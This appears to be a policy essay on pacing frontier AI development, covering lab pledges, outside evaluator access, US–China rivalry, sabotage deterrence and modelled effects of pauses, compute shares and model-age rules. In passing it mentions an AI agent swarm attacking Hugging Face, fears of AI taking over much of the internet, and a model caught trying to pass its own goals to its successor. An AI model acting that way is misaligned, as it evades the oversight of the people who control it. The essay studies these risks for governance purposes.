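None of these slowdowns was a response to a milestone in automating AI research, although OpenAI named rapid progress in its internal research as one reason for urgency in August. A developer can pass such a milestone without any accident, so companies that stop only when an agent breaks into something might use up much of the lead time before they see a reason to slow down.

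### The calls for a slower pace

Before most of these pauses, developers' own employees had asked for a way to slow down. In July, staff at leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes it as a call to be able to pace AI development, a weaker demand than slowing down immediately. thezvi argues that companies and governments must lay the groundwork early because they won't have time once they need it. OpenAI responded that the world might need to pace AI progress "at some point in the future". Some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees signed the letter.

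Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that the time to slow down had come. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, but he believed an extra year or two would now be very useful.

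Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. He also wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult, and democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access on its own. Such access doesn't slow development by itself, because it only lets evaluators check limits that someone else has to set.

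OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to admit evaluators on similar terms. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but offered no specific policy, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support and that President Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Chinese state media were also hostile. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. Altman's promise on evaluator access was therefore the only new promise the essay drew from a rival.

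### What followed by December

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team of evaluators from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can demand narrow redactions, and METR can object to these in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

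Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs approval to publish. CNA also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that each company chooses its own reviewers. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that the labs are doing something useful but not giving the full access they promised, because they have intellectual property to hide. The heavy redactions in METR's November report support that reading.

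Anthropic continued to release models. On 9 November, it announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, with improvements in coding and reasoning. According to Sambad English, the company withheld from general release some other advanced models that did not meet its standards, and limited its own staff's use of one model while testing continued.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and set out principles for a law. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), these include requiring risk assessments before a developer trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, and letting regulators block either. Developers would also have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next generation, and regulators could extend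 the wait.

The waiting period that Amodei wants the law to impose on everybody is the proposal most directly aimed at the lead time, since it would slow the feedback loop. Anthropic will try a voluntary version for models that advance the state of the art. It lasts 14 days, about a sixth to a quarter as long as the proposed legal one. During the wait, Anthropic may still use a model for safety and security research if it judges the model safe to use internally. The shorter length may partly reflect caution about a new procedure, but it also fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a firm might accept a slower pace alongside its rivals that it would not accept alone.

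### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic's earlier safety policy committed it to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios reports that the company withdrew this pledge in February 2026, arguing that one developer's pause could backfire if others carried on. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

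OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that defines its "critical" rating, has had a related clause since April 2025. It allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In August, it said it would revise the framework.

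Each clause is reasonable for one company, because if a rival is already selling a dangerous model, a careful developer that holds back its own may lose customers without making anyone much safer. The clauses become a problem when several companies have them.

Suppose that developer A will pause only if it is six months ahead, while B and C will keep strict safeguards unless a rival releases a comparable model without them. A is three months ahead when it finds a danger that its safeguards can't contain. Because its lead is too short, it releases the model anyway, and B and C relax their safeguards in response. All three have kept their commitments, but they are now selling models that they would once have considered unsafe. B and C would have kept their safeguards if A had paused. The next time A faces the same choice, it can cite the weaker safeguards at B and C as a reason not to pause.

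A promise to stay somewhat safer than a rival, like OpenAI's, limits how far safety standards fall but doesn't stop them from falling. The other developers still settle just above the level of the least careful one.

Developers behaved better in 2026 than these clauses suggest. OpenAI released Astra saying that its safeguards were sufficient, and did not claim that a rival's behaviour had lowered the standard it had to meet. Anthropic delayed its next model even though its closest rivals may be only a few months behind. A six-week delay is a modest sacrifice, though, and we don't know what either company would do if safety required a year.

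A company that promises to continue if its rivals do gives them a reason to continue, but it could instead encourage them to stop by promising to stop if they do. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included all the relevant parties. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposed a more detailed version, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and, if a model fails, other developers also pause related work. This would work only if each company believed the others would really stop, which six evaluators at one company can't establish.

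### Would a joint slowdown protect the largest companies?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Alberto mentions the more cynical reading that Amodei's essay was a marketing ploy ahead of the share sale.

A joint slowdown could help the leader. If one developer is three months ahead and every developer halves its speed, that lead grows to six months because rivals need twice as long to reach the same point, and the leader's best model stays the best on the market for longer. Safety requirements also have fixed costs, such as secure test environments and staff to deal with evaluators, which a small company has to recover from fewer customers.

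However, Amodei's proposed rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier. Developers further behind could continue at full speed until they got close enough to face the same limits. The 60-to-90-day wait would also set the leader back the most, since it has the best model to use for research. A company that wanted a law to protect itself would probably ask Congress to override stricter state laws and limit its liability for accidents, but in the passages that thezvi quotes, Amodei opposes a broad override of state laws and any weakening of liability.

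Karpf also opposes continuing the race, and calls the present contest between a handful of unrestrained companies "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". His complaint is about who sets the limits, so it supports leaving them to regulators and gives little support to having no limits at all. Amodei partly agrees, writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

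Antitrust law is a more practical obstacle. American law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a court might treat an agreement to develop better products more slowly as such a restraint, even if its purpose were safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the idea that competition itself could be too dangerous to allow. AI developers that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

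Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should meanwhile set voluntary standards together. Shared standards for testing or security are easier to defend than a shared limit on the speed of development, because companies can meet them and still compete on how fast they improve their models. For the same reason, they would do less to lengthen the lead time.

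A law imposing the limit would remove most of the antitrust problem, since the companies would be obeying the government instead of agreeing among themselves. Without a law, the legally safest option is for each developer to decide alone whether to slow down, but a developer has the least reason to slow down if it would be the only one doing so.

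## How do rival states respond to a public warning?

A government can order its developers to slow down even if they can't lawfully agree to do so among themselves. But a public warning strong enough to justify such an order will also reach rival governments.

Suppose an American developer announces a milestone with 18 months of full-speed work left before rapid acceleration. A Chinese developer is six months behind, so it has 24 months left. Chinese officials could give it more money and chips, but it would have to work a third faster than the American developer to reach rapid acceleration first. If research speed follows the square root of compute, as in the earlier examples, that takes about 1.8 times as much research compute. A smaller boost wouldn't directly shorten the lead time before rapid acceleration, but a 20% increase in speed would cut the American developer's lead from six months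 to two, and the American developer might then hurry.

Chinese developers could also copy American work. Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, could bring them close to the best American models cheaply. It would rarely take them past those models, so it too would shorten the lead time mainly by making American developers nervous. Stealing a model that had passed the milestone would matter more, because the thieves could run the same automated engineers on their own chips. A developer that might suddenly lose its lead to theft would also be less willing to use that lead to slow down.

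Rival officials could instead threaten to sabotage American training runs or data centres. The threat would lengthen the lead time if it worked, but if it failed, it might lead developers to hide their progress, so that their own government learned of a milestone late and had less usable time.

The two governments could instead negotiate. An agreement to slow down would lengthen the lead time if each side could check that the other was complying. Talks alone would not lengthen it, and if both sides kept developing AI at full speed, six months of talks would use up a third of the 18 months.

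### Why a precaution can look like a bid for advantage

The "security dilemma," a concept from international relations, affects all of these choices. A state that takes precautions out of fear can make its rival less safe. The rival can't be sure of the motive, so it takes precautions of its own, and both may end up worse off even if neither wanted an advantage.

In September, Amodei called for a slower pace, along with tighter controls on chip sales to China and a crackdown on distillation. He wanted democracies to have a large enough lead to be able to slow down. To see how this might look from the other side, suppose that countries A and B normally progress at the same speed and A is ahead by six months' worth of work. A restricts chip sales, which halves B's speed, and promises to halve its own speed for a year to work on safety. If A keeps its promise, each country does six months' worth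 of work that year, and A's lead stays the same. If A breaks its promise, it ends the year 12 months' worth of work ahead. The chip controls slow B immediately, but B can't see how fast A's developers are working, so it has to prepare for a broken promise.

The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute. If the United States wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its access to computing power, she asks, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

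Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can easily disagree about who is ahead. They think a state might risk war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was evidently improving itself very quickly. For now, they expect many policymakers to dismiss such AI as science fiction, which makes war less likely but leads governments to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI. A credible public warning could make governments take that danger more seriously, but it could also make war more likely.

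### Sputnik and the missile gap

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The same type of rocket could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. Within a year, the United States had created NASA and the defence research agency ARPA, and Congress had approved far more money for teaching science, mathematics and languages.

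American intelligence estimates from 1957 and 1958 projected that the Soviet Union could have about 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy made the supposed missile gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. President Eisenhower had seen photographs from spy planes that gave him reason to doubt it, but he kept them secret. In September 1961, using new satellite photographs, the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians now usually put the number at about four.

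By then, Kennedy had already asked Congress for money to speed up the Minuteman and Polaris missile programmes. The corrected estimate didn't reverse the build-up, and by 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles on land and 656 missiles on submarines. The Soviet Union tried to put missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for being behind. By about 1970 it had more than a thousand intercontinental missiles.

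The false alarm probably made the build-up faster and larger, but it doesn't explain the whole build-up. The Polaris programme began before Sputnik, and American planners would have wanted missiles that could survive a surprise attack in any case. The alarm began with a real Soviet achievement, from which Americans wrongly inferred a large arsenal. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting about his missiles.

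US officials took almost four years after Sputnik to correct their overestimate of Soviet missiles, even though they could photograph launch sites from above. A government that misjudged a rival's AI progress could easily use up an 18-month lead time before it discovered the mistake.

### The American reaction to DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's reasoning model o1 at a much lower price. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in one day, and President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call". Part of the shock came from reports that DeepSeek had spent only about $6 million on training. That figure covered only the final training run of an earlier model, not the research behind it.

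American policy that month was set before the panic over DeepSeek, not in reaction to it. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, on 21 January. Trump signed an order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI on 23 January, four days before Nvidia's shares fell. Altman did say that OpenAI would bring some releases forward because of DeepSeek. The company released o3-mini within days, but it had already said in December that it planned to do so around the end of January.

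The alarm was clearer in arguments about regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning to the American government in March 2025 about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws also warned that the United States would lose the AI race to China without the ban. The House passed it in May, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

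Chip policy changed only briefly. In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence, and that summer it let sales resume. Nothing in those months resembled the founding of NASA, perhaps because private companies were already spending so much on AI that a government programme seemed unnecessary. In contrast to Sputnik, the episode suggests that intense public alarm about a rival can lead to little state build-up.

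### How China and the United States answered the call for pacing

Chinese officials responded to Amodei's essay within two days. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, and that all parties should work together. An editorial in the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The week before, American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models. China's Commerce Ministry replied that the claims were groundless and that many AI companies use distillation.

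Global Times objected mainly to the measures aimed at China, such as the chip controls. Amodei had proposed those measures together with a slower pace, so we can't tell how China's government would have answered an offer to slow down that didn't include them.

Some Chinese engineers objected to the slowdown itself. Exame (2026) reports that Zhang Xuanming, a researcher on Alibaba's Qwen models, wrote that people who already have resources can withstand a pause, while those still building their careers can't. Ronny He, an engineer at the Chinese company MiniMax, asked why Americans always got to define the game and change its rules. Their complaint would still apply if the United States dropped its chip controls, because a pause keeps latecomers behind whoever leads when it starts.

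According to Exame, Chinese companies are speeding up instead of slowing down, but its evidence doesn't show that they are responding to the warning. The Chinese developer Z.ai announced on 13 September, a day after the essay, that it had raised 33.5 billion yuan (about $5 billion), with 60% for its next model and a system that could train itself. It must have started raising that much money before the essay appeared. Leading Chinese researchers had also submitted a paper the previous week that set out five stages towards AI that improves its own code. Chinese developers were therefore working towards automated AI research before the warning.

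The same weekend, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article that described AI as the main arena of rivalry between superpowers and called for stronger safety systems and global governance. None of these statements came with a budget or an order, so we can't tell from them whether the Chinese government spent more on AI after September.

The day after the essay appeared, Trump refused to slow down and said that the United States was leading China. In November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific countries in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a report that Trump, after talking to Xi Jinping on the same trip, said both leaders wanted regulations.

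The clearest change in American policy was a Commerce Department rule, issued on 16 November, that made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in overseas data centres and tightened scrutiny of exports to several other countries. Amodei had asked for tighter chip controls, but the rule came during a scandal at Nvidia involving an alleged Chinese spy and suspected chip smuggling, which explains it at least as well. American officials also kept allowing licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The Chinese Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

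### Did the promised AI dialogue take place?

American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI in the days before Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After the summit, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting by November, and a channel for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report.

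The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, leads the American side. Around 10 November, he said that the two countries had begun the work by establishing the dialogue, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. He said they were still setting up the incident channel, and that he expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release.

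Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI's safety risks. English-language news outlets don't appear to have reported any separate session of the dialogue that month, so it is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. Officials may have met privately, or the two governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as that exchange.

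The most specific result from Shenzhen concerned weapons. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Even if both sides kept the agreement, it would have little effect on the lead time because it doesn't limit research.

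The incident channel could matter more after a milestone, but only if the governments treat the milestone as an incident. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably qualify. A developer that automates its own research harms nobody at first, and under the present vague terms neither government seems to have a duty to report the automation.

### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the usual case for an American race undermines itself. Supporters of the race tend to assume that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a state that is losing has a strong reason to attack before the winner finishes. Racing also gives states reason to take greater risks with AI they may not be able to control, and a decisive advantage could let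 whoever holds it escape democratic limits. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does too.

The table gives invented values for how good each outcome is for one country.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 8 | 3 |

If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 8p + 3(1 − p), so holding back is better when p is above 60%. A warning that leads each country to expect the other to race could push p below 60% and start a race that neither wanted.

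The argument depends on setting the value of winning alone at 8. If it were 12, racing would be better at every value of p, and trust would make no difference. The more likely someone thinks it is that a rushed superintelligence would escape human control, the lower the value they will choose. Much of the dispute over national racing is therefore about how dangerous the technology is.

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who later wrote the 2026 paper with Rendall, raise a different objection to racing in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. Spies might soon copy the winner's technology, for example, and Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from a superintelligence. This objection doesn't combine easily with the objection that racing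 could provoke a war, because a losing state has less reason to start a war if the victory would be less decisive.

The opposing argument is that slowing down would give the advantage to an authoritarian rival. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would make AI safer, because the United States could use some of it for extra safety work at the critical moment. He also feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, a fear Rendall and colleagues accept as reasonable.

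They reply that Aschenbrenner assumes the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack and would then use its lead to work on safety. The second assumption looks doubtful after Trump's refusals. The first is more plausible than they suggest, because they find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop apparently harmless research by a nuclear-armed rival.

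Rendall and colleagues also say that China doesn't appear to be racing towards superintelligence. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they warn that talk of a race could provoke a real one. Their evidence comes from China's public behaviour, which would look much the same if China had a secret programme. Z.ai's plans show that at least some Chinese companies want AI that trains itself, but a company's ambition is weaker evidence that China is racing than a state programme would be.

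Abiri argues that it makes no sense to drop safety rules, because doing so would give up safety permanently for a lead that lasts only months. He cites a measure on which the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A supporter of racing could conclude instead that a country with such a small lead must not lose any time.

Abiri adds that well-designed rules often don't slow companies down, so removing them gains little speed. That may well be true of rules about documentation or testing, but it can't be true of a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days before a model helps to build its successor, because the wait is meant to slow development.

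### Could the threat of sabotage prevent a race?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states could deter each other from racing by threatening sabotage. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance in AI, its rivals would disable the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks that degrade training runs and possibly going as far as physical attacks on data centres. Because each state would expect this response, none would make the attempt.

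A rival's threat to attack an AI project could lengthen the lead time without a treaty if it deterred the project's owner. The rival would have to see that the project was under way, be able to damage it badly, and convince the owner that it would attack. Nuclear deterrence is stronger because states can detect a missile launch within minutes, and few people doubt that the weapons would destroy their targets.

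Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether cyberattacks would stop a project, and they cite critics who expect mutual sabotage to fail. Rapid acceleration could also come mainly from better software running on existing chips, and a developer can spread those chips over many sites. An attack might then delay the leader by a few months, which would lengthen the lead time somewhat but also narrow the leader's advantage and give the leader a reason to hurry afterwards.

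Public warnings are a particular problem when states threaten to attack rival AI projects, because an announced milestone would signal to a rival that it was time to strike. A developer that feared an attack would have reason to keep the milestone secret, even from officials who might leak it. The threat could therefore shorten the usable lead time even if nobody carried it out.

### Does fear matter more than the measured gap?

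Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argues in the newsletter ChinaTalk that a larger American lead might not make the United States willing to slow down. People in Washington told her that stricter export controls and measures against distillation would widen the lead and make a slowdown more comfortable. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

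Qian notes that Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index, yet many people still believe that China is catching up or winning. She thinks they mistake China's other strengths for leads in AI. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn the extra power into useful computing. Many people also expect Chinese researchers in America to return home, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. Qian concludes that the size of the lead Americans think they need depends more on perceived threats than on benchmarks.

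Trump's reply to Amodei fits this view because he said the United States was ahead but still refused to slow down. The missile gap is a stronger historical parallel because the American build-up continued after the intelligence agencies corrected their estimates.

However, Trump has reasons to refuse that have little to do with China. He told the Shenzhen summit that superintelligence was "almost completely good" and that he opposed anything that would stifle it. If he would reject limits anyway, fear of China may be more a justification than a cause, and reassuring Americans about China would change little. A government moved mainly by fear of China would also be unlikely to keep licensing H200 sales there.

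Some decisions seem to depend on the measured gap. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, and Anthropic's six-week delay is well within most estimates of that lead.

It can also be reasonable to want a larger margin than the best estimate suggests. Suppose officials think their country is six months ahead, but the true lead could be anywhere from two to ten months. If they insist on staying ahead, they can safely give up only two months. If better measurement narrowed the range to five to seven months, they could give up five, even with the same best estimate. In that case, uncertainty limits how much they can give up, and evidence could reduce that uncertainty where reassurance can't.

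How much Qian's point about electricity matters depends on how long a slowdown would last. An opinion article in The Brussels Times argues that China is adding generating capacity much faster than the United States, and that agreeing to slow down now would limit China just as this advantage begins to count. If the slowdown lasted only a few months, the shortage of chips would almost certainly matter more than electricity. China could make more and better chips of its own over several years, although Bessent thinks that its chip industry is "probably many years behind".

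The November chip rule could test Qian's argument. If the rule widens the measured lead in 2027, American officials who have said a larger lead would make them comfortable with a slowdown will have less reason to delay one. If they then ask for an even larger lead, Qian was probably right about them.

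## How much time could a deliberate slowdown add?

A government that ordered its developers to slow down would first have to choose what to limit. In August 2026, shortly after employees of the leading companies published their open letter, the AI Futures Project proposed four options for the United States: a temporary pause, fixed shares of computing power for customers and safety research, a minimum age for models that help with AI research, and a cap on the risk that each company runs. The group would start with the pause, which needs the least preparation, and work towards the risk cap. Along the way it would use either the compute shares or the age rule, but not both.

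### What each limit would do

During a pause, no company could make its frontier models more capable, including models it hasn't released. The government could enforce this by requiring companies to use their chips only for outside customers and leave the rest idle. If research stopped completely, the pause would add its own length to the lead time, whether it came just after the milestone or near the end of the lead time. In practice it would add less, because a company could generate training data in advance and store it for use after the pause, and its human researchers could keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models.

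The compute rule would reserve at least 70% of a company's computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the code and results of the safety work. Auditors then wouldn't need to judge whether a project was about safety, because a company that did capabilities research with the safety share would pay for it and give its competitors the results. But companies may keep their best code out of anything they must publish, which would make the safety research less useful. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a share of about 5% and let auditors approve exceptions.

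A company could get round the compute rule by disguising research as work for customers. It might sell access to an outside firm that used the model to generate training data and sold the data back, or it might train on records of its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would ban both and put auditors inside the companies. Even so, it assumes in its modelling that the published safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. In the earlier square-root example, cutting research from half of a company's chips to 5% stretched the 18-month lead time to 57 months. The extra 5% would reduce that to about 40 months.

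The AI Futures Project says a fixed compute share also adds time at the wrong stage. Most of the extra months come while AI is still relatively weak, as in the earlier example with strong feedback (k = 2), and few come when progress is fastest and mistakes are most dangerous.

The age rule would add more of its time later than a compute limit would. It would let companies use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. Suppose the rule starts on the day of the milestone, and the speed of research depends on how capable the developer's models were nine months before. With k = 2, the lead time grows from 18 months to nearly 30. About 6.6 of the added months fall in the first half of the distance and 5 in the second half. A compute limit that added the same total would add 8.5 months in the first half and only about 3 in the second.

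The effect depends on the length of the wait and the strength of the feedback. On the same assumptions, the 14 days that Anthropic is trying voluntarily would add just under a month, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would add about three to five months. With k = 4, the nine-month rule would add almost 18 months, and with no feedback it would add nothing. The AI Futures Project thinks this could make the rule acceptable to people who doubt that AI will speed up its own development, since they would expect little delay. The rule would also let the public use each model before that model started work on its successors.

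To enforce the age rule, auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. Exemptions for safety research and testing would give companies more ways to disguise other AI research. A developer could also keep fine-tuning an old model and argue that the original training ended long ago.

A risk cap would add time only where independent assessors saw danger. A company could sometimes meet the cap without slowing down, for instance by choosing a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read, or by withdrawing a model caught trying to pass its own goals to its successor. The added time could range from nothing to an open-ended halt. The AI Futures Project considers a risk cap the best option if a government does it well, but companies would press the assessors for lenient judgements, and a government could use harsh judgements to punish a company it disliked. Outsiders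 would find either kind of bias hard to prove.

The group's example of a cap, about 1% a month for each of three companies, would also let risk add up over a long slowdown. If all three used their full allowance for 18 months, and their risks were independent, the combined chance of catastrophe would be about 42%. Over 36 months it would be about 66%. Regulators would have to set a lower monthly cap for a longer slowdown. Otherwise, a company that went slowly could end up running more total risk than one that hurried.

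### How long could one country hold back?

Those calculations leave out rivals. Suppose China is six months behind the United States and keeps working at full speed. If American developers stop completely, China catches up in six months. If they work at half speed, China catches up in twelve months, but the American developers have still lost six months of work by then. A gentler slowdown spreads the same loss over a longer period.

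Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, calls this "burning a lead" and notes that it adds only as much time as the lead itself. The 5% compute rule would slow American research to about 32% of its former speed, and a six-month lead would last about nine months. A country acting alone therefore could not reach the 57-month lead time. The AI Futures Project estimates that domestic limits could add at most about a year, while an agreement with China could add years and perhaps decades.

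Most estimates put China four to nine months behind the United States. Epoch AI has measured an average gap of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. An article in the newsletter ChinaTalk puts the current gap at six to seven months. Epoch AI uses public release dates, but American developers often keep their best models internal for months, so the ChinaTalk article suggests adding about two months to the American lead.

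The gap has also moved in both directions this year. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found leading Chinese models with publicly available weights matched closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July but ninth by mid-September, according to the Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). In late November, after Washington tightened the rules on renting chips, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap could widen to nine months.

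These figures measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, but a slowdown depends on how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, draws this distinction, and the two times can differ a great deal. The AI Futures Project puts China only four to eight months behind but estimates that it would take about a year to catch up if American developers halted, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and using American algorithms.

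That estimate might be too high. If Chinese companies reproduce each American advance about seven months after it appears, they would catch up about seven months after a halt. They would need longer only if they relied on new American models along the way. Copying the best existing model would get harder only as they got close to it.

### How much does China gain by following?

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has estimated how far behind China would be if its companies didn't copy American models through distillation. ChinaTalk and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours both describe the method. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have risen with compute, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months.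 The institute estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, as much as if Chinese companies had four times as many chips.

A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months, and a fourfold gain from distillation is worth 6.5 months. Subtracting that gain from the 13 months for all four doublings leaves a lead of 6.5 months. This is close to the seven months Epoch AI measured, which gives the method some support. ChinaTalk gets its figure of 13 to 14 months by adding the 6.5 months from distillation to the measured gap, so its estimate depends on the same calculation and doesn't confirm it.

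The evidence is weakest on how much distillation helps. ChinaTalk calls it scarce, and the Institute for Progress relies partly on DeepSeek's published experiments. In one of these, training a small model on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model raised its score on a maths test from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. That is a large gain, but a small model learning maths from a larger one at the same company falls far short of matching the frontier across many skills. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, cited in the same article, thinks a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation, which implies a lead of a year at most.

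The same arithmetic gives an estimate of how much the compute rule would shorten the lead. Suppose companies in both countries now use half their chips for research. If only the American companies cut their share to 5%, their research advantage would shrink from 16-fold to 1.6-fold. At 3.25 months per doubling, that would eventually support a lead of about two months, which distillation could then erase. The lead would shrink gradually, because the companies would keep what they had already learned. ChinaTalk is right that halving compute would shorten the lead less than people might expect, by only 3.25 months, but a tenfold cut would remove most of it.

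### Would slowing the leader slow the follower?

If American AI companies slow down, Chinese companies have fewer new advances to copy, so they slow down too. ChinaTalk calls this copying "drafting" rather than "distillation", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone else. Chinese companies can copy American models' answers, learn which techniques work, and buy training data and practice environments a few months later at a much lower price. They may also benefit from stolen secrets.

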